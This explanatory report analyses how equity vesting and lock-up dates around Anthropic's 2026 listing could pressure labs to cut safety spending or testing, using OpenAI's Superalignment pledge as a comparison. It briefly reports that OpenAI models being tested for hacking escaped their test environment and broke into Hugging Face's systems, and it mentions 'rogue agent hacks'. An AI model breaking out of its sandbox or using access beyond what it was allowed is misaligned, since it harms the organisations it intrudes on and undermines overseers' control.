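The co-founders appear to have aimed to raise $250 million each. An amendment to the prospectus on 10 November proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and at the $74 midpoint the 3,378,378 shares each co-founder sold would have brought in almost exactly that amount. Strong demand raised the price to $83, which added about $30 million to what each received. Each sold only about 1.4% of their stake.

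### What staff could sell on the first day

Under Anthropic's final prospectus, current and former employees, consultants, and the directors and officers who are not co-founders could together sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The limit is 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, which implies that the group has about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at the offering price.

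Press estimates of staff wealth are of a similar size. About 5,300 employees reportedly held a total of $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That would average $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. This total may differ from the lock-up group's because that group also includes former employees and consultants.

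The 10% limit may let staff sell more than 10% of their vested shares. MarketWatch reports that the lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares the company has yet to issue under options, restricted stock units and convertible notes. If the 10% also counts unvested equity, an employee with 10,000 shares and units, of which 4,000 have vested, could sell 1,000, or a quarter of the vested part.

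It is unclear how many shares staff sold that day. Investors traded 857 million shares in all, but many of those probably changed hands more than once. Directors and executive officers must report their trades, but other employees do not. By 26 November, no director or executive officer had reported a sale on the open market, and one director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offering price.

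The first trade, at 11:50am, was at $111.50, but by the close on 24 November the price had fallen to $81.91. An employee who sold 1,000 shares at the opening price received about $29,600 more than one who sold at that close.

### Releases by date and by earnings report

The rest of the lock-up ends in stages. The table combines MarketWatch's and Novaknown's readings of the final prospectus, and the co-founders' total is calculated from their holdings.

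| When | Who can sell | Newly eligible shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff, former staff, consultants, non-founder directors and officers | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Probably investors for the most part | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | As above | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | As above | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | As above | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Staff (another 35% of their shares) and others | 1.7 billion |
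| About 180 days after the listing | Co-founders (29% of their shares) | About 480 million |

More shares can be sold after later earnings reports, until all can be. The four fixed dates are probably for investors, because the releases include non-voting shares, which belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners. Novaknown also says the December release is for larger holders and puts the next employee release after the annual results.

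Early press calendars were nearly right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) was based on the 10 November amendment, which set releases at 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date. Counting from 18 November gives the same four dates as the final version. The first-day maximum for staff fell from 316 million shares to 315 million.

Novaknown reports that larger holders can sell 1.8% of their shares on 15 December. But even 1.8% of all 15.5 billion locked-up shares would be only 279 million, less than the 303 million due for release. Either smaller holders can sell a higher percentage that day or one of the figures is wrong.

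The release after the annual results matters most for staff. If they hold about 3.15 billion locked-up shares, it would let them sell another 35%, or about 1.1 billion shares, more than three times what they could sell on the first day. The date depends on when Anthropic publishes its results, probably in February or March 2027.

Anthropic's staff will be able to sell shares two trading days after the quarter's official earnings come out, whereas executives at ordinary listed firms may sell before investors have seen them.

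After a lock-up ends, insider-trading law still bars people from selling while they know important information that isn't public. In August 2026 Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees to sell through 10b5-1 plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, which cites The Information. Under such a plan, a holder gives a broker instructions while the holder has no inside information, and the sales can go ahead even if the holder later learns some. The plans would spread sales out instead of bunching them in the windows after earnings reports.

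SpaceX also staggered its lock-up. The first release, in August 2026, more than doubled the number of shares available for public trading, and another 12.9 billion are due for release by mid-2027.

### When the co-founders can sell

The co-founders' 180-day wait ends in mid-May 2027. Each still holds about 237 million shares, and 29% of that is about 69 million, worth $5.7 billion at the offering price. That is 20 times as many shares as each sold in the offering.

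Anthropic's seven co-founders could sell all their ordinary shares and still control a majority of the votes on most matters. Executives elsewhere sometimes keep vested stock for its votes, but the co-founders' majority comes from a separate holding. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, owned by a company the co-founders control, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and has no claim on profits. However, the co-founders do not choose most of the board, because a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic has the power to elect a majority of the directors.

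The co-founders have also pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, although the pledge is not legally binding. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already put 4.6 million shares into charitable funds. If they all keep the pledge, each will retain roughly 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the offering price. They would still have a reason to care about the price of the shares they give away, because a higher price would make their gifts larger.

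### Executives' grants at Anthropic

Anthropic still grants equity to its co-founders, who already own a great deal of it. In February 2026 it gave Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the president, about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units each, according to Gerut. In July it made a refresh grant of 537,000 more units. The units began to vest only once the company listed, and they continue to vest quarterly over several years if the holder stays.

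Anthropic has a policy of paying its seven co-founders equally, though it publishes pay figures only for the Amodeis because the other five are not executive officers. Each co-founder had 639,500 units due to vest by late November, worth $53 million at the offering price. The co-founders must wait about six months to sell them because of the lock-up, so even at a listed lab, equity can vest long before it can be sold.

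These grants are large by ordinary standards but small compared with what the co-founders already own. If the remaining 2.3 million units vested evenly over four years, about 144,000 would vest each quarter, worth $12 million at the offering price. That is 15 times the average vesting equity in the study by Edmans and colleagues, but only 0.06% of a co-founder's stake. The end of the lock-up therefore matters far more to the co-founders than any quarterly vesting date.

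Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, joined in 2024 and received options on 1.4 million shares, as Stanciuc reports. Because Rao is an officer but not a co-founder, he could sell from the first day. A finance chief also has much more influence over budgets than most employees who could sell then.

### OpenAI's listing plans and its chief executive's equity

OpenAI reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, days after Anthropic, according to BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* (2026), which cites Barron's and other outlets. A confidential filing lets the regulator begin its review but does not commit a company to list. Anthropic's shares began trading more than five months after its draft filing, and OpenAI could take longer or withdraw.

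Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 did not give him a stake. If that is still true, Altman has no vesting date and no shares to sell. OpenAI's other executives and staff do hold equity, so the company could still face pressure before a tender offer or a listing. A public prospectus would have to disclose any grant Altman has received since, and its vesting terms.

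## How safety spending at an AI lab differs from research spending in the studies

Investors can see less of an AI lab's safety spending than of a listed company's research budget, and a manager about to sell shares has the most reason to cut spending that investors can't see. But the other conditions for harmful cuts are harder to meet. Stopping safety work would save Anthropic little relative to its value, unless it sold the freed computing power to customers or released models sooner. The co-founders who run Anthropic have also sold only about 1.4% of their shares.

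Two episodes seem relevant to whether equity affects safety spending, but neither separates the effect of equity from other causes. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and reportedly fell far short. Anthropic announced a training delay less than two weeks after listing.

### What outsiders can see

The studies tracked research spending at listed firms over time using audited totals. Nobody outside an AI lab has an equivalent series for safety spending, because accounting rules do not require a separate figure for it.

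Anthropic voluntarily disclosed an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that labs could report: how they allocate computing, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents.

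A single week's figure is little evidence of a trend. If the share of computing used for safety fell from 6% to 5%, safety researchers would have lost a sixth of their computing, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had changed its policy or one large experiment had ended. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could report the same percentage while shifting effort towards the product.

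OpenAI gave a different kind of figure in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers. The 20% applies to an unknown part of OpenAI's work, so it does not show that OpenAI spends more on safety than Anthropic.

Outside inspectors can see more but may be unable to publish it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessment did not cover safety budgets, but the same argument for secrecy would apply to a detailed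 breakdown of how a lab uses its computing power.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every computing job and its purpose, and publish totals for each type of use. They accept that labs could cheat under the basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error could be larger than all of Anthropic's safety computing in July, which was 6% of its research computing alone.

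Partial disclosure may also change what a lab cuts. In Stein's model, managers avoid cutting what investors can easily identify. A lab under pressure would therefore be more likely to shorten pre-release testing than to cancel an announced safety programme.

### What a cut would be worth

A listed company that cuts its research staff reports higher profits almost at once. A lab that takes computers away from its safety team may save nothing, because it has often already promised to pay for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The lab benefits from a cut only if it finds another use for the computers or buys fewer later.

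In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab that divides its computing among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes AI models more powerful. Extra computing for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses, which either reduces the service customers get now or delays later models. A lab that cuts safety research can therefore serve more customers or develop its next model faster.

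Anthropic's spending on computing for safety can be estimated only roughly. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of this went on research and half on serving customers, and the July week was typical, safety would have used about $300 million of computing in the quarter, less than 2% of Anthropic's reported revenue of $17.0 billion.

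If the company stopped paying for that computing, it would save $1.2 billion a year. Investors who expected the saving to last forever and required a 10% return would value it at $12 billion. That is 0.8% of Anthropic's market value, which was about $1.5 trillion on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

Selling the computing to customers could be worth much more. It would give them 6% more capacity, and if they bought all of it at current prices, revenue would rise by about $1 billion a quarter. The share price would rise by 6% at most, and probably by less, because investors pay mainly for future growth, which a single reallocation would not increase. These figures exclude safety staff salaries.

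Releasing a model sooner could also raise revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the third quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and links it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. At that pace, revenue rises by about 19% in six weeks. If a six-week delay stopped all growth during that time, the following quarter's revenue would be almost $4 billion lower.

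The real loss would probably be far smaller, since the company would keep selling and improving its existing models. But even a tenth of the full amount, about $400 million, is more than the estimated cost of a quarter's safety computing. Delayed releases may therefore be the most expensive part of safety spending, and a company's accounts don't record the revenue it would have earned by releasing a model earlier.

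Anthropic's market value in late November was about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so this quarter's profit can explain very little of it. Investors learn more about the company's future from its revenue growth and the quality of its latest model. An executive who wanted a higher share price would therefore have more reason to rush a release than to cut the safety payroll. Researchers looking for myopia at a lab should examine how long it tests each model, as well as how much it spends on safety.

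### When safety work supports the price

Some safety work pays for itself quickly because customers notice when it is missing. A business that lets AI agents handle its files and accounts has good reason to leave a supplier whose agents leak data or ignore instructions. Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributes the company's lead at the time of its first filing largely to an early focus on business customers.

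A lab can also lose the time it hoped to save if it has an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Constantin reports that this breach, along with strong results from an unreleased model, led OpenAI to stop some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Bad news that arrives within weeks can lower the share price before an executive sells.

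Dario Amodei argues that caution also helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after hearing this from candidates who had turned them down. Amodei has an interest in this account being true, and candidates may also give the reasons they expect an employer to like.

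The threat of lawsuits gives a lab another reason to spend on safety. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone would give labs the right incentives.

These commercial reasons are much weaker for research into the dangers of future models, because today's customers gain nothing from it. In Gan's model, if the chance of a catastrophe is 25% at full speed, moving computing from customers to safety early on lowers it to 14%. Nearly all the people who would benefit own no shares in the lab, so longer vesting would not give its managers enough reason to pay for this research.

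Some investors may dislike a commitment to safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people and a stated public purpose. Axios suggests that some investors could value the stock less as a result. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress and revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*.

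### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's co-founders can cut safety spending and own a great deal of stock. Dario Amodei runs the company and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The co-founders could gain from a higher share price when their lock-up ends in about May 2027, but a cut would hurt them if its damage appeared before then.

The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic created it to help balance profit against its public purpose. Trustees with no shares to sell have no financial reason to want a high share price on a particular date.

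But the Trust influences spending only indirectly. It can replace directors, but a board normally approves budgets in outline and leaves managers to decide how many computers each team gets. The directors it elects may own shares even though the trustees have no stake. The duty to balance different interests also doesn't require a minimum level of safety spending.

Employees may be able to help override this check. Anthropic issues employees other than its co-founders a separate class of share that carries votes on certain limited matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the co-founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. If that reading is right, the Trust has the least power when the people with the most equity to sell agree with one another.

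OpenAI's arrangement differs because a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and received a stake of about 26% in the company when it restructured in 2025. The foundation has no vesting date, but it gains from a higher valuation. Sam Altman had no equity at the time of the restructuring, so any pressure from vesting or an approaching sale would have to come mainly through other executives and staff.

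### What equity does to ordinary staff

Most people who hold equity in a lab do not set its budget, but their pay can still affect its safety work. Chang, Fu, Low and Zhang (2015), in *Non-executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation*, found that US firms that gave more stock options to non-executive employees produced more patents and more heavily cited ones. The link was stronger when the options took longer to expire. The options seemed to work mainly by encouraging employees to take risks, and less by making them work harder.

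Long-dated equity could therefore help safety researchers pursue projects that will probably fail but would matter a lot if they succeeded. Risk-taking is less desirable in the people who decide whether a model is ready for release. The study uses patents, which measure invention, so it cannot show whether options make staff more or less careful. Many lab employees also hold restricted stock units, which encourage risk-taking less than options do.

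Equity also affects how long people stay. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied companies that granted options to a large part of their workforce. Fewer employees left in the years after a large grant, but departures rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen. The options seem to have delayed resignations more than they prevented them. Safety researchers who joined a lab at about the same time might also leave at about the same time, and this would set back their work even if nobody had cut its budget.

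Staff can sometimes influence much larger decisions. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The crisis put in doubt a tender offer that the company had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many of those employees stood to lose money, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or afraid that the company would collapse, so it is hard to infer their motives from the episode.

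### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, over the next four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing that OpenAI had already secured. Josh You estimates that the company's spending on computing grew about threefold a year. If capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. It was also unclear from the wording whether the team would receive its computing evenly or mostly in the final year.

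Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%.

Investors in Stein's model cannot check a promise to invest, and outsiders could not check OpenAI's promise until staff began to leave. OpenAI's equity terms may have made the problem worse. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take former employees' vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. Even without those terms, an employee with a large unsold stake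 would have had a reason to keep quiet about a broken promise.

The shortfall occurred during the same period as the tender offer, but it had other possible causes. Demand for ChatGPT was straining OpenAI's computing supply, the company was racing to release new models, and the fight over Altman's dismissal had divided its leadership. Any of these could have left the team short. There are no monthly figures for the team's computing, so nobody can tell whether its allocation fell as the sale approached or was low from the start. Altman also reportedly owned no equity, so the shortfall can't be explained simply by a chief executive preparing to sell his shares.

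### Anthropic's delay after listing

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

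*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If the company has about 5,300 employees, the second group alone is about 2% of the workforce.

Anthropic appears to have decided on the delay before it listed, so the announcement may not contradict the theory that an approaching sale makes managers cut long-term spending, even though staff had been free to sell some of their shares for 11 days. EconoTimes reported on the first day of trading that the company's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights. This was almost certainly the same delay.

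The co-founders sold shares in the offering around the time they made this decision, but they sold too few for the theory to predict a cut. An executive selling 1.4% of a stake gains from a hidden cut only if it adds about 70 times as much to the share price as it takes from the long-run value. The delay was also public, while the theory mainly concerns cuts that investors cannot see. An executive could announce a delay and still neglect less visible safety work.

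Anthropic had other reasons to act. It was campaigning for laws to slow AI development, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day it listed. It had also paused some training in September, well before the listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused some training in August, while still private. Labs have therefore paused training both while public and while private, usually after an incident.

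It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a lab can release a model weeks late without slowing its underlying research much.

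Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but the main news was already in the prospectus. Anthropic was also due to join widely followed MSCI share indexes at the close of trading that day. Dina had noted that this would bring in buyers, because funds that track an index must hold its members. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The price rise therefore cannot show what investors think a six-week delay is worth.

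A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training. If so, it gave up little by pausing. To check this, outsiders would need Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision. The evaluators Anthropic is bringing in, with access similar to an employee's, could compare that schedule with what happened and publish the answer if the company let them.

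## What four-year schedules, cliffs and refresh grants predict for safety spending

Routine vesting should cause few visible dips in an AI lab's safety spending, because quarterly instalments and overlapping grants spread vesting evenly over the year. The theory predicts the most pressure to cut that spending before dates when many people can sell shares at once, such as a listing, a tender offer or the end of a lock-up.

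If a lab with a $100 million safety budget behaved like the listed firms that Edmans and colleagues studied, it would cut about $11 million a year. The cut could be under $1 million if the people who set the budget sell little of their stock. These figures are inferences from theory and research on other companies, and nobody has yet tested them at a lab.

### How overlapping grants smooth vesting

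Suppose the employee with the 4,800-unit grant also receives a refresh grant of 1,200 units on each anniversary. Each refresh grant vests over four years at 75 units a quarter, with no cliff. The table shows unvested units at the start of each year, just after that day's vesting and any new grant.

| Year | Units vesting each quarter | Unvested units | Unvested units without refresh grants |
|---|---|---|---|
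| 1 | 0, 0, 0, then 1,200 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 375 | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 450 | 4,500 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 525 | 3,900 | 1,200 |
| 5 onwards | 300 | 3,000 | 0 |

After the cliff, quarterly vesting changes only once a year. The largest change is a 43% drop in year five, when the original grant has run out.

Vesting varied much more from quarter to quarter for the chief executives in the study by Edmans and colleagues. The standard deviation of the number of shares vesting per quarter was 2.2 times the mean for the average executive, compared with 0.22 times the mean for this employee in years two to six. A lab department head on this schedule would have almost none of the variation that the study relied on.

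Hiring people at different times smooths the total further. A lab might recruit 400 people a year on these terms, each of whom stays for five years. If 100 join every quarter, 780,000 units vest every quarter. If all 400 join in January, 1,140,000 units vest in the quarter when the newest recruits reach their cliff and 660,000 in each of the other three. Real labs grow unevenly, so a burst of hiring would produce a burst of vesting a year later, but mostly among people who do not set budgets.

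On a flat schedule, any pressure from vesting would lower spending all year round instead of causing a dip on particular dates.

### What a cliff does to new staff

A cliff concentrates vesting in one quarter, but for people who have been at the lab for a year, few of whom control a safety budget. It is more likely to affect safety spending through the fear of dismissal, which in Laux's model pushes an unproven manager towards quick results.

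An employee dismissed in month 11 under a one-year cliff loses all 4,800 units. Without the cliff, the employee keeps 900 and loses 3,900. At $50 a unit, the loss falls from $240,000 to $195,000, so removing the cliff weakens the pressure by about a fifth. The change matters more to someone who worries only about the next few months, because under the cliff 1,200 units vest on a single day.

For safety work, this predicts a change in the kind of project rather than in the total budget. A new team leader who fears dismissal might choose an evaluation that produces results in three months over research that may take three years. A new product manager with the same fear might press for an early release, and the lab's accounts would show neither choice.

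Laux's model also predicts that firms with more valuable long-term projects will let more equity vest early. OpenAI's decision to drop its cliff fits this prediction, but competition for researchers explains it at least as well. OpenAI's staff must still wait to sell vested shares, so its arrangement partly resembles the early vesting and delayed sale that Laux prefers. However, a tender offer may let them sell long before anyone knows whether a safety project worked.

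Laux suggests that a company could also get a similar result by letting some equity vest automatically when it dismisses someone, or by requiring executives to announce in advance that they intend to cash out. Investors would then know to look more closely at recent spending, so a hidden cut would be less likely to fool them.

### How far refresh grants lengthen the horizon

Refresh grants give long-serving staff something to lose if the share price later falls. Suppose an employee sells units as soon as they vest. Just before month 48, an employee without refresh grants holds only the last 300 units and is about to sell them, so they would gain from any hidden cut that raised the price. With refresh grants, they hold 2,325 units and are about to sell 525, so a hidden cut benefits them only if it adds at least 3.4 times as much to the share price as it takes from long-run value. From year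 five, the required ratio varies between 6 and 9.

These ratios assume that the damage appears before the next quarter's units vest, but damage from safety cuts may stay hidden for much longer. From year five, the average unvested unit is about 20 months from vesting. If nobody notices the damage for a year, the employee will have sold 1,200 of the 3,000 units, and the required ratio falls to 1.5. After two years they will have sold 2,100, and they would benefit even from a cut that costs the company twice what it adds to the share price.

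Four-year refresh grants should therefore discourage cuts that soon lead to lost customers or embarrassing failures, but they do much less to protect research into dangers that may be five years away.

The date of a refresh grant can also affect incentives. Companies may set a grant's value in dollars and convert it into units at the current share price. A $60,000 grant converts to 1,200 units at $50 but 1,000 at $60. Suppose a hidden cut temporarily raises the price from $50 to $60 on the day an employee receives this grant and 525 older units vest. The employee gains $5,250 by selling the vested units at the higher price, but receives 200 fewer new units, which would be worth $10,000 once the price falls back. Someone about to receive a large refresh grant may therefore prefer a low share price on the grant date.

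Refresh grants also give employees a continuing reason to fear dismissal. At the end of year four, the employee would lose 3,000 units if dismissed, compared with none if the original grant were the only one. By Laux's reasoning, that should make managers who are secure in their jobs more patient and those at risk of dismissal hastier. A study that combined the two groups could find no average effect even if refresh grants strongly influenced both.

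Refresh grants can do little to change the incentives of Anthropic's co-founders in either direction, because their existing stakes are so large. Researchers should also be careful about treating the timing of such grants as independent of executives' wishes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company is exempt from some requirements for independent directors, including those on its pay committee, but may choose to meet them anyway.

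### Why shared sale dates matter more

A shared sale date lets many people sell a large part of their holdings at once, often after years of waiting. Anthropic's lock-up shows how much the incentive can vary between dates. The table gives the most that each group could sell and the minimum ratio of price gain to long-run loss at which a hidden cut would benefit the seller.

| Sale | Largest part of the holding | Price gain needed, relative to the loss |
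|---|---|---|
| Co-founders in the offering | 1.4% | 70 times |
| Staff on the first trading day | 10% | 9 times |
| Staff after the 2026 results, if they have already sold 10% | 39% of what is left | 1.6 times |
| Co-founders in about May 2027 | 29% | 2.4 times |

These are upper limits on sales, so actual incentives will usually be weaker. Staff might keep their shares, and the co-founders might sell as little in May as they did in November.

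A hidden cut might add 1% to the share price and take 0.1% off the company's long-run value. An employee with $10 million of shares who sells $1 million would gain $10,000 on the shares sold and lose $9,000 on the rest, a net gain of $1,000. A co-founder who sells $280 million and keeps about $19.7 billion would gain $2.8 million and lose $19.7 million. The employee probably has no say in the decision, and the co-founder, who does, would be about $17 million worse off.

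That calculation leaves out the shares the company itself sells. Anthropic issued about 1.1 billion new shares in the offering, so each extra dollar on the price brought it about $1.1 billion. MarketWatch reports that 13.4 billion shares were outstanding afterwards, so this is about 8 cents a share. In the example, the extra cash would add about $16 million to the co-founder's remaining stake, bringing them close to breaking even.

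A hidden cut before the offering would therefore have benefited a co-founder if the price gain was more than about 10 times the loss, rather than 70 times. The gain comes from new investors overpaying. A listing can thus create pressure even when executives sell none of their own shares. According to Reuters, no existing shareholders sold in the 2026 listings of SpaceX or the chipmaker Cerebras, but by this reasoning their managers still had a motive to get a high price.

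The pressure should also come at a predictable time. Anthropic's staff can sell more shares shortly after the company reports its 2026 results. A spending cut can improve those results only if the company makes it by 31 December. A new model or an announcement could still raise the share price in January or February. The relevant accounts for the co-founders' release in May are probably those for the first quarter of 2027.

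Later releases should matter less. MarketWatch reports that more shares will become available to sell about every two weeks after each earnings report. Someone who can sell a little that often has less reason to care about the price on any one day.

Staff at a private lab may not know when they can next sell their shares, which could make them more eager to get a good price when they can.

### How large a cut might be

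Edmans and colleagues reported an 11% fall in investment. For a $100 million annual safety budget, that would be $11 million a year, or $2.75 million in the quarter when the equity vests. If the true figure is closer to 3% of a quarter's investment, the cut would be only about $0.7 million of a $25 million quarterly budget.

The estimate does not scale in proportion to the dollar value of the equity. If about $12 million of a co-founder's units vest each quarter, roughly five times the study's standard deviation of $2.3 million, simple multiplication would imply a 57% cut in safety spending every quarter. But those units are a tiny part of the co-founder's stake, so the incentive to cut is far weaker than for an ordinary executive with the same amount vesting. Edmans and colleagues also point out that a board may block a very large cut.

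What gets cut may matter more than how much. Suppose outsiders can easily identify $80 million of the budget, which pays for named teams and published research. The other $20 million pays for work they cannot see, such as extra rounds of testing. If managers took the whole $11 million from this hidden work, they would cut its budget by 55%, and the lab could lose more than half of its extra testing while keeping every public commitment.

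Managers might instead cut the hidden part by 11% and leave the rest alone, which would save only $2.2 million. The studies of listed firms cannot show which is more likely at a lab. But the concentrated cut is a serious possibility, because companies in Thomas and colleagues' study of toxic releases seemed to save on pollution control without significantly reducing research.

A lab can cut testing time as well as spending. Shortening an eight-week testing period by 11% could let it start selling the model about six days earlier, though the lab would record no saving in its safety budget.

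The figure changes again if the people who decide sell only 1% of their holdings. Rearranging Stein's formula gives the extra return that a manager demands from a hidden project before approving it:

*h* − *r* = (1 + *r*)(1 + *a*/*r*) × *w*/(1 − *w*)

Only the last term depends on how much the manager sells. It is 0.136 for a manager who sells 12%, roughly the average in the study before counting shares that had already vested. For a manager who sells 1%, it is 0.010. If cuts shrink in the same proportion, the $11 million falls to about $0.8 million.

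This may be too large a reduction. If the vested shares they already held are included, executives with the study's average holding would also have been selling only about 1% of their holdings. By that measure, they resemble a lab's founders, and there is no reason to reduce the $11 million. The smaller figure is more plausible if, as seems likely, most of the study's effect came from a minority of executives who sold a large part of their holdings. Researchers could check this by estimating the effect separately for executives with large and small vested holdings.

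### Tests with filings and release dates

Anthropic's listing makes it possible to test some of these predictions, because its executives must report their share trades and the lock-up calendar is public before most of the dates arrive. Researchers could follow the study by Edmans and colleagues. They would use the terms of each grant and the lock-up to predict when an executive can sell, then check whether safety work changes before then.

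Novaknown counts only eight officers and directors at Anthropic who must file the trading reports. According to Gerut, only two of the seven co-founders are executive officers, so the others' later sales may never appear in these filings. But listed US companies must disclose each quarter whether officers and directors have adopted preset trading plans, which would reveal before a sale that an executive intends to sell.

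Several of Anthropic's lock-up dates probably apply mainly to investors, who do not decide how many people or computers each safety team gets. If managers cut safety work because they are about to sell their own shares, the cuts should come before the staff and co-founder dates but not before the investor dates in December, January and early February. Equal cuts before every date would count against that explanation, and might mean instead that managers worry about any large sale that could lower the share price.

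More than 900 million shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, came out of lock-up on 6 August 2026 (Towfighi, 2026, *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*). xAI is only one part of SpaceX, so cutting its safety budget would do little for the share price. If xAI's safety work fell as much as a stand-alone lab's, that would suggest some cause other than the share price.

Testing time is probably the best thing to measure. Researchers could count the days from the end of a model's training, or from its first use inside the lab, to its public release. They could also ask outside evaluators how long they had access to each model. The theory predicts shorter testing for models released in the months before managers can sell, compared with similar models from the same lab at other times. Equal or longer testing then would count against the prediction.

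A study of one lab could reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose testing times have a standard deviation of 15 days, and the lab releases 12 models, half of them shortly before a sale date. The study would have a good chance of detecting a reduction of about 25 days, but it would need more than 200 models in each group to have the same chance of detecting a reduction of four days. Finding no significant difference at one lab would therefore be only weak evidence against a cut of the size estimated above.

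Combining data from several labs would help distinguish an effect of share sales from coincidence. Suppose testing time is equally likely to rise or fall when share sales have no influence. It would then fall before the main sale date at all five labs only 3% of the time, or 6% of the time with four labs. This simple test ignores the size of the changes, and it works only if the labs do not shorten testing together because they are racing one another.

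Staff numbers are easier to track than spending. Researchers could estimate how many people work on safety from job advertisements, published papers and professional profiles. Departures alone would be misleading, because people may leave once they can sell their shares. A lab that is cutting safety should advertise fewer safety jobs and transfer more people out of safety teams, relative to the rest of the lab. If safety and product teams shrink by the same proportion after a sale date, the better explanation is that selling shares made it easier for people to resign.

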